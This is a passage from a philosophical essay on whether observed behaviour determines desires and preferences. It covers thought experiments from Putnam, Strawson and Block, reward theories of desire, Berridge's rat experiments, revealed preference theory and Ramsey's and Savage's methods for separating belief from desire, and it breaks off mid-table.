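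The comparison with addiction is apt, since people do sometimes want things they see no point in. The birdwatcher is less helpful to Pineda-Oliva, because the birdwatcher probably enjoys watching the bird, while Pineda-Oliva acknowledges that the radio man need not see anything good in what he does. The disagreement is over whether a desire has to make an action look worthwhile to the agent or only has to produce it. Either way, an onlooker with a full record could tell the man from a radio enthusiast. The enthusiast smiles when the music starts, and the two would give different answers if asked why they did it. Quinn's case is therefore a problem for anyone who infers a desire from one pattern of action, but it doesn't show that two agents could behave alike in every way and have different desires.

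### A wider role, and beings that cannot act

Functionalists avoid the radio case by defining desire in terms of more than its effects on action. On their theory, which is the kind Lewis's method yields, a desire is an inner state that has enough of the effects Brandt and Kim list, on feeling and attention as well as action, and perhaps also affects what the person learns. "Enough" is vague, but the radio man's state affects only his actions, so a functionalist can say that he has at most something like a desire.

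The wider role also accounts better for the strength of desires. A father may do less for his daughter's welfare when he is sleepy, and may shudder at the thought of a dog biting her but not at the thought of chickenpox, even if he judges the two about equally bad for her. It would be strange to say he cares less about her welfare when he is tired. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory that measures desire by a single effect has trouble with such variation. A functionalist can say that the desire is constant and one of its effects has temporarily weakened.

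Galen Strawson argued that desire does not require any disposition to act. In *Mental Reality* (1994) he described the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground and care intensely about the local weather. They hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains, but they can neither move nor speak and have no disposition to do so. Strawson thought that they plainly have desires. If he is right, one Weather Watcher could long for sun and another for rain, and an onlooker could never discover the difference by watching them.

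A dispositional theorist might answer that a Weather Watcher would bring out the sun if it were able to. Milligan argues in *Whimsical Desires* that this makes the theory trivial. If the conditions that trigger a disposition may include abilities the creature has never had, anyone who desires anything will count as disposed to bring it about, and the disposition no longer helps explain what the desire is. Federico Lauria describes a related case, a severely depressed Romeo who still wants Juliet to be well but has lost every disposition to act. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this case is even conceivable.

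Romeo's case seems quite conceivable, since a person can lie in bed unable to do anything and still be glad of good news. But Romeo used to act, and other people with the same wish do act, which makes it easier to accept that he has a desire. The Weather Watchers have no such history. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that a disposition to act cannot be the core of wanting, but finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is essentially tied to pleasure and displeasure. One could accept the Weather Watchers and say that attention or imagination makes their hopes desires.

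### People who never show what they want

*Brains and Behavior* (Putnam 1965) describes beings who can act but conceal what they feel. The "super-spartans" feel pain and dislike it, but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and mention pain only in a pleasant, even voice. After millions of years, their children are born with the same convictions about hiding pain. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", suffer as much as anyone, but they never show it and will not even admit to knowing what pain is.

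Putnam took this to show that pain is the usual cause of a pattern of behaviour, not the pattern itself. He compared pain with polio, which doctors identified by its symptoms until they found the virus. They then concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word kept its meaning, because it had always meant the disease that normally produces those symptoms.

His story needs some adjustment to apply to desire, which is more closely connected with action than pain is. Imagine a people who long to sing but think singing so shameful that they never sing, hum or speak of music. Their neighbours think singing just as shameful but have no wish to sing. A dispositional theorist can say that the first people are disposed to sing, but that a stronger desire holds them back, and that they would sing if they lost their sense of shame. This is a good answer if something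 could persuade them. But if nothing they could ever encounter would change their minds, the two peoples would behave alike in every situation open to them. The only remaining difference would be in what they would do if their other attitudes were different, and that is no longer a fact about behaviour alone.

Putnam argued that desires could be detected in ways other than through behaviour, which answers the objection that a desire nobody could ever detect is no desire at all. He imagined scientists who pick up waves from human brains and learn to decode them into the person's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain. This evidence would not be conclusive, Putnam added, because scientists might later find a second kind of wave and decode it into gloating about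 how well the first had fooled them. But scientists accept that there is cadmium in the sun because of lines in its light, without checking directly, and Putnam saw no reason to require stronger evidence in psychology.

### A machine with an answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block asked whether a system could behave perfectly with almost nothing going on inside it. He imagined a machine that converses by teletype for an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them and stores every string in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the person replies, the machine does the same with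 the conversations that begin with everything said so far.

The machine would give sensible answers to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any joke it told would be one its programmers had written. He argued that the same method would work for a robot with a body, because sense organs can register only a limited number of distinguishable inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence of inputs.

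Block's subject was intelligence, but the example also applies to desire. If Aunt Bertha dislikes draughts, the machine will ask the visitor to close the window, complain if he refuses and thank him if he agrees. A single state would produce all three remarks in Aunt Bertha, but the machine stores them as separate entries in a list, none of which makes another more likely. A functionalist will therefore say that the machine does not want the window closed. A dispositional theorist who considers only overt behaviour has to say that it does, or at least that the robot does once it can get up and close the window itself.

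One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a visitor had just ten possible remarks at each of 50 turns, the list would need 10⁵⁰ branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block admits that his machine is possible only in a rather strained sense. It is still a counterexample to a definition, but it gives little reason to fear that any real agent with rich and flexible behaviour works this way. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, disqualifies it. This is harder to defend in the case of the robot, whose behaviour Block stipulates to be as good as a person's in every situation.

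### Desire as the brain's reward system

Timothy Schroeder (*Three Faces of Desire*, 2004), later joined by Nomy Arpaly (*In Praise of Desire*, 2014), treated desire as Putnam treated polio. Acting, feeling pleased and paying attention are the symptoms, and the desire is whatever normally causes them. They looked for a natural kind, one that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction, and concluded that the brain's reward system fits best. On their theory, to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, 2024).

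"Reward" has a technical meaning here. The system keeps a running estimate of how much reward is coming and compares it with what arrives:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected.

A positive signal makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If the smile produces a positive signal in his brain, he wanted her to smile, or wanted something the smile stood for, such as her approval. He has the desire even when he is asleep, because the desire is the way his reward system is organised rather than any particular burst of activity.

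Pober accepts Arpaly and Schroeder's general approach but identifies desire with the reward that the system expects, rather than the reward it receives. He describes Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. Homer buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory he had not wanted the bar, because it gave him no reward. Pober thinks he obviously had. His main argument is that a desire has to cause a person to try to get something, but the person receives the reward only after getting it.

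An experiment on monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992) illustrates the difference. The monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the midbrain dopamine system, which releases the chemical signal that Schroeder identifies with reward learning, became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the system became more active when the light blinked and no longer responded to the juice. Pober would say that the trained monkey's desire for juice is the standing state that makes it respond to the light.

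On either version, behaviour alone could not settle what an agent wants. A creature could have a desire without being able to move or feel, as long as it could represent things and learn from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to believe, since nobody learns the word "desire" by hearing about reward learning. Schroeder can answer that nobody learned the word "water" by hearing about hydrogen. But the comparison assumes that "desire" names whatever causes the familiar signs, whereas a functionalist thinks that producing enough of those signs is what makes a state a desire.

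| Case | Disposition to act | Wider functional role | Reward system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who turns on radios | He wants to | Probably not, since he shows one effect of many | Only if turning them on works as a reward |
| Weather Watchers | No desires, unless the triggering conditions are very broad | They have desires | They have desires if the weather drives their learning |
| People who hide their wish to sing | They want to, but only a change in their other attitudes would reveal it | They want to | They want to, if singing would count as a reward |
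| Look-up robot | It has desires | None | None, since its list never changes |

### Whether two agents could behave alike and want different things

The cases suggest a general argument that behaviour does not fix desire.

1. Two agents can have all the same behavioural dispositions.
2. The inner causes of their behaviour can nevertheless differ in kind.
3. What an agent desires depends partly on what kind of inner causes its behaviour has.
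4. So two agents can have the same behavioural dispositions and different desires.

The first premise must describe movements without mentioning the mind. Block notes that the same series of motions could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on its mental cause. If the onlooker recorded a movement as throwing, her record would already include part of what she was trying to infer.

The argument also needs a further premise, that some inner differences matter to desire even though they leave behaviour unchanged. Many such differences do not matter. Block imagined Martians who behave just like us, trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on quite different engineering principles. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, and it would be just as unreasonable to deny that they want things. His look-up machine is supposed to be different because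 it lacks the kind of rich processing that intelligence requires, though he admitted he could not say exactly what kind that was.

Anyone who identifies desires with dispositions to behave denies the third premise. Owens (2014) also denies it. He argues that attributing a disposition does not pick out an inner state with a causal role, but that dispositions can still explain behaviour causally. Philosophers who think a desire is a state of the whole organism, which it has because its behaviour supports a certain interpretation, reject the premise too. Pineda-Oliva's position is less clear. He calls desires dispositions but defines them by how they interact with beliefs and perceptions, so he could agree that the look-up robot has no desires.

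Functionalists accept all three premises, but they count only differences in causal role. On their view, two agents with the same network of causes and effects want the same things, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Defenders of the reward theory also accept the premises but can count other differences too. If a creature had states that seemed to work like our desires but had nothing to do with reward learning, a functionalist would say that it had desires, while Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that it had none.

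### Wanting without liking

Functionalists and reward theorists both expect the familiar effects of desire to have a common source. Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggest that, in rats at least, two of these effects do not. In a study reported in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in rats, removing up to 99 percent of the dopamine from two brain regions that matter for reward. Such rats do not eat or drink on their own and will starve surrounded by food unless someone feeds them by tube.

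To test whether the rats without dopamine still enjoyed food, Berridge and Robinson put solutions directly into their mouths and filmed their faces. A normal rat licks its lips and sticks out its tongue rhythmically when it tastes sugar, and gapes when it tastes bitter quinine. The rats without dopamine did the same. They also came to react with disgust to a taste that had previously made them ill. They seemed to like sugar as much as ever but did nothing to get it.

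Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found the reverse in 1991. They electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region, which made rats eat much more. But when given sugar during the stimulation, the rats showed no more signs of liking it. Berridge and Robinson proposed that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward and anything that signals it, and that "liking" depends on other processes. They used the distinction to explain why addicts can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

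The facial reactions are indirect evidence of pleasure. Rats still lick at sugar and gape at quinine after surgeons disconnect the brain above the brainstem, so the reactions do not prove that a rat feels anything. "Wanting" in quotation marks is also narrower than wanting in the ordinary sense. A cue can trigger it without any belief about how to get the reward, and it may draw an addict towards a drug that she would sincerely say she doesn't want. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that one mechanism drives pursuit of a reward and another drives reactions to it.

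This is a problem for any theory that treats desire as a single thing. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that the release of dopamine is pleasure, and that episodes of pleasure are desires. The rat findings are strong evidence against the first claim. They are less of a problem for Schroeder, who holds that dopamine normally causes pleasure but is not identical with it. However, the rats' new disgust is difficult for him to explain, because it suggests that the rats could still learn what was worth having. Pober acknowledges that Berridge and others dispute whether these brain circuits compute reward at all.

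A functionalist can say that a rat with only half of the role has something like a desire for sugar, and that "desire" clearly applies only where the effects occur together, as they do in healthy animals. Paul Griffiths has a stricter rule for terms meant to name natural kinds. As Pober explains it, scientists should drop a mental term if it turns out to cover two neural kinds, just as they should drop "jade", which covers two different minerals. Under that rule, psychologists might have to drop "desire" and speak only of its components. But jewellers still find "jade" useful, and an onlooker may likewise find "desire" useful, because wanting and liking occur together in most of the people she watches.

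### Whether there are any desires

Paul Churchland drew a more radical conclusion in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He agreed that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a theory, which he called folk psychology, but argued that the theory is probably false because it explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and does not fit with what the natural sciences have found out about human beings. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. When a better theory came along, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that it was really oxygen. Churchland expected neuroscientists to reach the same conclusion about desires.

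Jerry Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that folk psychology works extremely well. If a stranger phones from Arizona to invite him to lecture and he agrees, the stranger can predict from a few words which airport he will walk into the following week. No neuroscientist could do as well by studying his brain. Terence Horgan and James Woodward (1985) added that it was unfair to blame a theory of action for failing to explain sleep, which it was never meant to cover. These are strong answers to the charge that folk psychology is a failure, but a successful theory can still be wrong about what exists, as when astronomers predicted eclipses quite well while believing that the sun went round the Earth.

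Another common reply is that Churchland refutes himself, since he presumably believes that there are no beliefs and wants to persuade his readers. He anticipated this objection, writing that a defender of vital spirits might similarly argue that anyone who denies them must have none, and so must be dead and unable to mean what he says. That argument assumes the theory in dispute, and so does the charge of self-refutation. Churchland still had to explain what assertion and argument are if they involve no beliefs or desires, and in 1981 he could only sketch some possibilities.

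Whether desires exist depends largely on how wrong a theory can be before the things it describes do not exist. People once thought that stars were holes in the sky or distant campfires, but astronomers did not conclude that there were no stars. On Lewis's definition, a state can be a desire if it fits the role closely enough. Berridge's rats show that the parts of the role can be separated, but the system that makes a normal rat seek sugar still does much of what people have always said desires do, whereas nothing did much of what people said phlogiston did.

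Owens's account offers a different defence. It holds that people who attribute desires are not claiming anything about inner states, so neuroscientists cannot refute them by failing to find such states. But anyone who accepts this defence must also give up Block's reason for denying that the look-up robot has desires, which is that the robot, despite having all the right dispositions, has no inner state that could count as wanting the window closed.

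## Preference as a pattern of choice or as its cause

Economists had a more practical reason to do without inner states. They explained people's purchases by the utility of the goods, which originally meant the pleasure the goods gave, and they could not measure pleasure. By the mid-1930s Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and others had reduced utility to a ranking, so the theory only had to assume that a shopper preferred one basket of goods to another. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from purchases alone.

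Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), calls this the best-known application of behaviourism in economics, though he adds that some historians doubt whether Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist. Samuelson introduced the name "revealed preference" ten years later. Strictly, the term means a ranking of options that an economist derives from someone's choices, without any claim about the mental causes of those choices.

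### Two weeks of falafel and coffee

Samuelson's main assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys one basket when he could have afforded another does not buy the other when he could have afforded the first. Suppose the student spends his lunch money only on falafels and coffees, and the prices change from week to week.

| | Price of a falafel | Price of a coffee | What he buys | What it costs | What the other week's basket would have cost |
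|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 falafels, 2 coffees | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 falafels, 4 coffees | $10 | $8 |

This record violates the weak axiom, because in each week he could have afforded the basket he bought in the other. We can't explain the violation by supposing that he likes the two baskets equally, because in either week he could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining $2 on more food, which he would have liked better than either basket alone. But he may have wanted more coffee in week 2 because he had exams. The axiom tests whether choices are consistent only if we assume that tastes stay the same.

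### From purchases to a utility function

The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can obey it and still buy A when he could have had B, B when he could have had C, and C when he could have had A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. A basket x is revealed preferred to y if the shopper bought x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. If x is revealed preferred to y, the axiom requires that he never buy y when x would have cost less.

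In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if it fits some utility function on which more is always better. A function fits if it gives each basket the shopper bought at least as much utility as any other basket he could afford at the time. Without the condition that more is better, the theorem would be trivial, since a function that gave every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.

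Afriat also showed how to construct the function. Let xᵢ be the basket bought in week i, pᵢ the prices that week, and pᵢ·x the cost of a basket x at those prices. The economist looks for numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of weeks i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

Uᵢ is the utility of the basket xᵢ bought in week i at prices pᵢ, and λᵢ is the value of an extra dollar that week. Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ) over all weeks.

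Suppose that in week 2 the student had instead bought 6 falafels and 2 coffees, which also cost $10. This is consistent with his first purchase, because the new basket would have cost $14 in week 1. If we set U₁ = 0, U₂ = 2 and both λs to 1, the utility of f falafels and c coffees is

u(f, c) = the smaller of 2f + c − 10 and f + 2c − 8.

With $10 to spend in week 1, he could not get the first expression above 0, and his basket has a utility of 0. In week 2 he could not get the second expression above 2, and his basket has a utility of 2. So in both weeks he chose a basket with the highest utility he could afford.

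However, we could equally have set λ₁ to 3. This gives a different function,

v(f, c) = the smaller of 6f + 3c − 30 and f + 2c − 8,

which fits both purchases just as well. Now someone offers him a choice between 6 falafels with 2 coffees and 1 falafel with 9 coffees. According to u, the first basket is better, by 2 to 1. According to v, the second is better, by 3 to 2. He could not have afforded the second basket in either week, since it would have cost $11 in week 1 and $19 in week 2, so his record gives no reason to trust one prediction over the other.

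Economists do make such predictions. They usually assume a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from observed choices, and compute what people would choose from other sets of options. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to eliminate utility ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions. In this tradition, though, a utility function is an intervening variable, a quantity calculated from choices, and nobody has to suppose that the student has one in his head.

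### The guest who leaves the last apple

Amartya Sen (1993) described a dinner guest whose ordinary choices seem to violate the weak axiom. He takes an apple when there are several in the bowl, but takes nothing when that same apple is the only one left, because it would be rude to take the last. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses a version in which he takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits these choices.

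An observer can make the guest's choices consistent by describing his options differently. Under the new description, he prefers taking an apple to taking nothing when another apple stays in the bowl, but prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. The apple he took and the apple he left are now different options, so his choices do not conflict.

But if observers may always redescribe the options, no choices will violate the axiom. The student's first record also becomes consistent if coffee in exam week is a different good from coffee in an ordinary week. The observer needs a rule about which differences count, and the natural rule is to count those that matter to the person choosing. It matters to the guest that an apple is the last one, but presumably not that somebody picked it on a Thursday. To apply this rule, the observer must already have some idea of what the guest cares about,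 which is what she hoped to learn from his choices.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must refer to beliefs when they describe a person's options, but not that they must refer to motives. According to Beck, she requires the description to fit what the person believes about the options and to include any feature that would change his choice if he believed it was present rather than absent. An observer who knows nothing about manners can apply this to the guest. If she adds a second apple to the bowl and he now takes one, she includes "the last apple" in her description. Beck objects that these are the features that the guest's preferences track, so Thoma is using information about his motives without calling it that.

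Thoma has a reasonable answer to this, since an observer can find out by experiment that a feature changes someone's choice without knowing why. A more serious problem is that her rule may include too much. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment tended to choose the stockings on the far right. If they noticed where the stockings were, Thoma's rule seems to make "on the right" part of the description, so the shoppers prefer stockings on the right. This might help a shop predict its sales, but it poorly describes what the shoppers wanted.

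### Whether a preference is more than a pattern

Dietrich and List distinguish the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use from the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. An economist could accept the first and reject the second, just as palaeobiologists rely on fossils but draw conclusions about the organisms that left them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accepted both claims in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) and held that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

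Critics of the second claim, among them the philosopher Daniel Hausman, argue roughly as follows.

1. People with different preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ.
2. Preferences help to cause choices.
3. A pattern of choices cannot cause the choices that make it up.
4. So a preference is not a pattern of choices but something that, together with beliefs, causes them.

Guala illustrates the first premise with two diners at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed. On Thoma's view, Tony was choosing only among the restaurants he believed were open, so he and Vincent faced different choices. This preserves the link between preference and choice, but an observer can no longer see what either man was choosing between. Guala thinks it also defeats the programme's purpose of avoiding psychological concepts.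 Thoma replies that economists can accept a limited role for beliefs and still treat preferences as behavioural.

The dispute over the other two premises is about causation. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can causally explain behaviour well when many different mechanisms could produce the same preference. One way to defend this is to say that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Changing the student's general pattern of choosing Lebanese food would change what he eats today. But today's lunch is part of that pattern, so it is doubtful that the change in his lunch would be an effect of the change in the pattern rather than part of it.

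Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open what the cause is. Hausman (2012) takes a preference to be a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a person's ranking of the options in light of everything they consider relevant. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that people have such rankings. She describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking would have to place coffee above tea on days without a meeting and below it on days with one, but on the first day she probably thought only about the taste. Beck replies that the preference need not be a conscious thought. It could be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on most days and would make her choose tea before a meeting.

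Dietrich and List argue more directly that preferences are real mental states. They claim that our best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. In any normal science, they say, we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever the best theories are committed to, as physicists do with quarks, unless we have reason to doubt the theories themselves. They count economics as a normal science, so they conclude that we should accept that these things exist. And because these things motivate actions and represent the world, as mental states do, they conclude that we should take them to be mental states.

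Afriat's theorem casts doubt on the first premise. It shows that if purchases are consistent, some utility function fits them, whatever produced them, so the appearance of a utility function in a theory of shopping is weak evidence of anything in the shopper. Dietrich and List acknowledge something similar when someone's choices over a set of options are perfectly orderly and fix a unique ranking. In that case, they say, one might think it a mainly metaphysical question whether the ranking is anything more than the choices. They have a stronger case with the polite guest. He may follow a rule of manners, want his hosts to think well of him, or dislike leaving an empty bowl. These explanations differ in what goes on in his mind, and he could probably tell us which is right.

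### Preferences without a mind

Guala rejects both positions. He holds that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that many different things can underlie it. Suppose pepperoni pizza once made Tony ill. The first time someone offers it to him again, he feels sick and refuses. The second time, he remembers the illness and decides against it. The third time, he refuses out of habit. Guala says Tony has the same preference throughout, although a different process produced each refusal.

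In other cases, the underlying process is not psychological. Guala imagines a buyer who compares cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and picks whichever wins on more of the three. She prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee of three people can have the same circular preferences about three candidates if it votes on them in pairs. The buyer's preferences are circular because she uses a shortcut to save effort, whereas the committee's are circular because of its voting rules. A university that wanted to fix the committee's preferences would have to change the rules, and advice on how to think about the candidates would not help. Economists also attribute preferences to households, and biologists find that hermit crabs given an electric shock are less willing to leave a good shell than a poor one.

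A functionalist can reply that committees and crabs have mental states too, if something in them plays the right role. Guala answers that no single science of the mind explains the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, so calling all these preferences mental doesn't help economists. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* goes further and argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions that link inputs to outputs. If that is right, Guala's disagreement with Dietrich and List is more about what to call preferences than about what they are.

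### Choices nobody has observed

The views differ more in practice when an economist wants to predict choices of a new kind. Dietrich and List argue that rival explanations of the same choices can lead to different predictions in new situations. The guest might take the last apple when nobody is looking if he wants approval, but leave it if he is following a rule. Dietrich and List therefore recommend looking beyond past choices, for instance by asking people about their reasons.

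Beck makes the point with Thoma's coffee drinker. Suppose an economist has only watched her on days without meetings, and gives her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function perfectly summarizes what the economist has observed, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, because that mechanism will make her drink tea before her next meeting.

A defender of revealed preference could answer that the pattern includes what she would choose as well as what she has chosen, so the function is also wrong about the pattern. This is correct, but the economist has no record of choices she has not made. To expect her to choose coffee next week, he has to assume that whatever led her to choose it before is still present and that nothing else relevant has changed. Guala does not think the economist always needs to know what led her to choose it. We can know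 that a vase is fragile, and handle it carefully, without knowing why it breaks. But Guala accepts that the more we know about what underlies a disposition, the better we should be able to predict behaviour in different situations.

### What people choose and what is good for them

Economists also use preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Gul and Pesendorfer allow only a limited test of whether at least one person would choose an alternative over what he has, while nobody else would choose what he has over the alternative. They are sceptical of more ambitious judgements. Their test avoids guesses about happiness, but it can go wrong when people choose by mistake. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado, so her choice doesn't show that more wasabi would do her good.

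If preferences are mental states, an economist can treat Sam's choice as a mistake and ask what she was trying to get. But even a well-informed preference may be for something that doesn't benefit the person who has it. Someone may want a distant forest to survive even though she will never see it, so Hausman distinguishes preference from welfare. Dietrich and List set these questions aside and defend mental states only as part of the explanation of behaviour. On Guala's account, a committee or a robot can have preferences, but it would take a further argument to show that satisfying them benefits the committee or the robot.

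A utility function built from purchases also cannot show how much a person benefits. If we doubled every number in the student's function, it would fit his lunch choices just as well. So we cannot compare his utility with another student's to decide who should get the last falafel.

### What a computed reward function claims

A reward function computed from behaviour can be a summary of choices or a claim about their cause. As a summary of the student's 200 lunches, it only has to reproduce the walks he took. One function might reward Lebanese food and another sunshine, and if both reproduce his walks, they are equally good summaries.

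Anyone who uses the function to predict where the student will go after the trucks swap places also assumes that something in him caused the earlier walks, will still be there tomorrow, and responds to what the function rewards. They need not assume that he calculates rewards, or that he has the feelings and thoughts that some philosophers require of a desire. But a good fit to the 200 lunches doesn't justify even this modest causal claim, because both functions fit them equally well.

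## Why actions fix beliefs and desires only together

A woman sees dark clouds through the window and picks up an umbrella. She presumably believes that it will rain, but this belief alone would not make her take the umbrella. She must also want to stay dry, since someone who wanted to get wet would leave it at home. Wanting to stay dry would not lead her to any particular action either, without beliefs about the weather and umbrellas.

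In books published in 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected that behaviourists cannot define a belief by behaviour without mentioning a desire, or a desire without mentioning a belief. A behaviourist who defines the belief that it will rain as a disposition to carry an umbrella has to add "if she wants to stay dry". One who defines the desire to stay dry as that disposition has to add "if she believes that it will rain". Lewis's method avoids this circle by defining belief and desire together, but an onlooker who knows neither still cannot tell which belief and which desire lie behind a particular action. Philosophers call this dependence "holism", because an action is evidence about a person's attitudes taken together, not about any one of them.

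### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1 unit, that getting wet would lower it by w, and that she thinks the probability of rain is p. The umbrella would keep her completely dry. If she leaves it at home, her expected loss is p × w, so she carries it when p × w is greater than 1.

Ines thinks there is an even chance of rain and would only slightly mind getting wet, so for her p is 0.5 and w is 3. Martin thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of rain but would mind getting wet much more, because he is wearing a borrowed suit, so for him p is 0.05 and w is 30. Each expects to lose 1.5 by going without an umbrella, and both carry one.

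More observations of this kind would not distinguish the two people. If an onlooker handed them heavier and heavier umbrellas, and knew how much of a burden each one was, she would find that both people stop carrying them when the burden exceeds 1.5. She would then know p × w exactly, but she could not identify p or w separately, because a belief of p = 0.1 with w = 15 would fit just as well, as would any other pair with the same product.

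The gap is usually much larger than this. In a decision problem with 10 states and 4 actions, 30 independent numbers fully describe the agent's policy. Rawat and Rust count 431 for the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads. Economists often narrow the gap by assuming "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If it rains on half of all days like this one, the assumption gives both Ines and Martin a belief of 0.5 and a w of 3, which is correct only for Ines. Even when the beliefs are known, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

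### Separating them with bets

In his essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to separate people's beliefs from their desires in three steps, by offering them choices between gambles.

1. Find something that the person thinks is as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she prefers prize A to prize B, but does not mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, the coin passes the test.
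2. Use the coin to compare the values of prizes. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. Enough comparisons of this kind give a numerical scale.
3. Use the scale to measure her beliefs. If she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a bet that pays B if it rains and C if it does not, her degree of belief in rain is (A − C)/(B − C).

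Suppose a theatre ticket is worth 100 to both Ines and Martin, and getting nothing is worth 0. A bet that wins the ticket if it rains is worth 50 to Ines and 5 to Martin, so their degrees of belief that it will rain are 0.5 and 0.05. In the umbrella example, the onlooker can now divide 1.5 by each degree of belief to find how bad each finds getting wet, which is 3 for Ines and 30 for Martin.

The statistician Leonard Savage started with beliefs instead, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a simple version of his method, the onlooker lets Ines and Martin each choose between getting the ticket if it rains and getting it if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart. Ines bets on rain and Martin bets on a heart. Since the prize is the same, their choices seem to depend only on which event each thinks is more likely. By changing the number of winning cards, the onlooker can measure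 their beliefs as precisely as she likes.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person maximises expected utility for exactly one assignment of probabilities to events. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. One axiom is that someone who would rather bet on one event than another must do so whatever the prize. Philosophers call such results representation theorems. These theorems are the most precise account yet of how choices could reveal both beliefs and desires.

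### When a prize is worth less in the rain

Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. The economist Robert Aumann questioned this in a 1971 letter to Savage. He described a man who thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man can choose to win $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He bets on her survival, because money would mean very little to him if she died. Someone using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than the coin is to land heads. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but that he was willing to live with it until someone found a better theory.

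The problem extends far beyond such tragic cases. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to state s, and let u(s, x) be the utility of outcome x in that state. An act f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s, so its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(s, f(s)),

where Σ means the sum over all states. Now choose any other probabilities p′(s), as long as they are zero only where p(s) is zero and nowhere else. Define new utilities by

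u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s)/p′(s).

Multiplying both sides by p′(s) gives p′(s) × u′(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x). Every term in the sum is therefore unchanged, and so is the expected utility of every act. An agent with the new beliefs and desires would make the same choice between any two acts as an agent with the old ones. Choices fix only the product of probability and utility in each state, just as the heavier umbrellas fixed only p × w.

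We can apply this to Martin by changing his probability of rain from 0.05 to 0.5. We then multiply his utilities in the rain by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and his utilities in dry weather by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

| | Martin as first described: rain | Martin as first described: dry | Martin rescaled: rain | Martin rescaled: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
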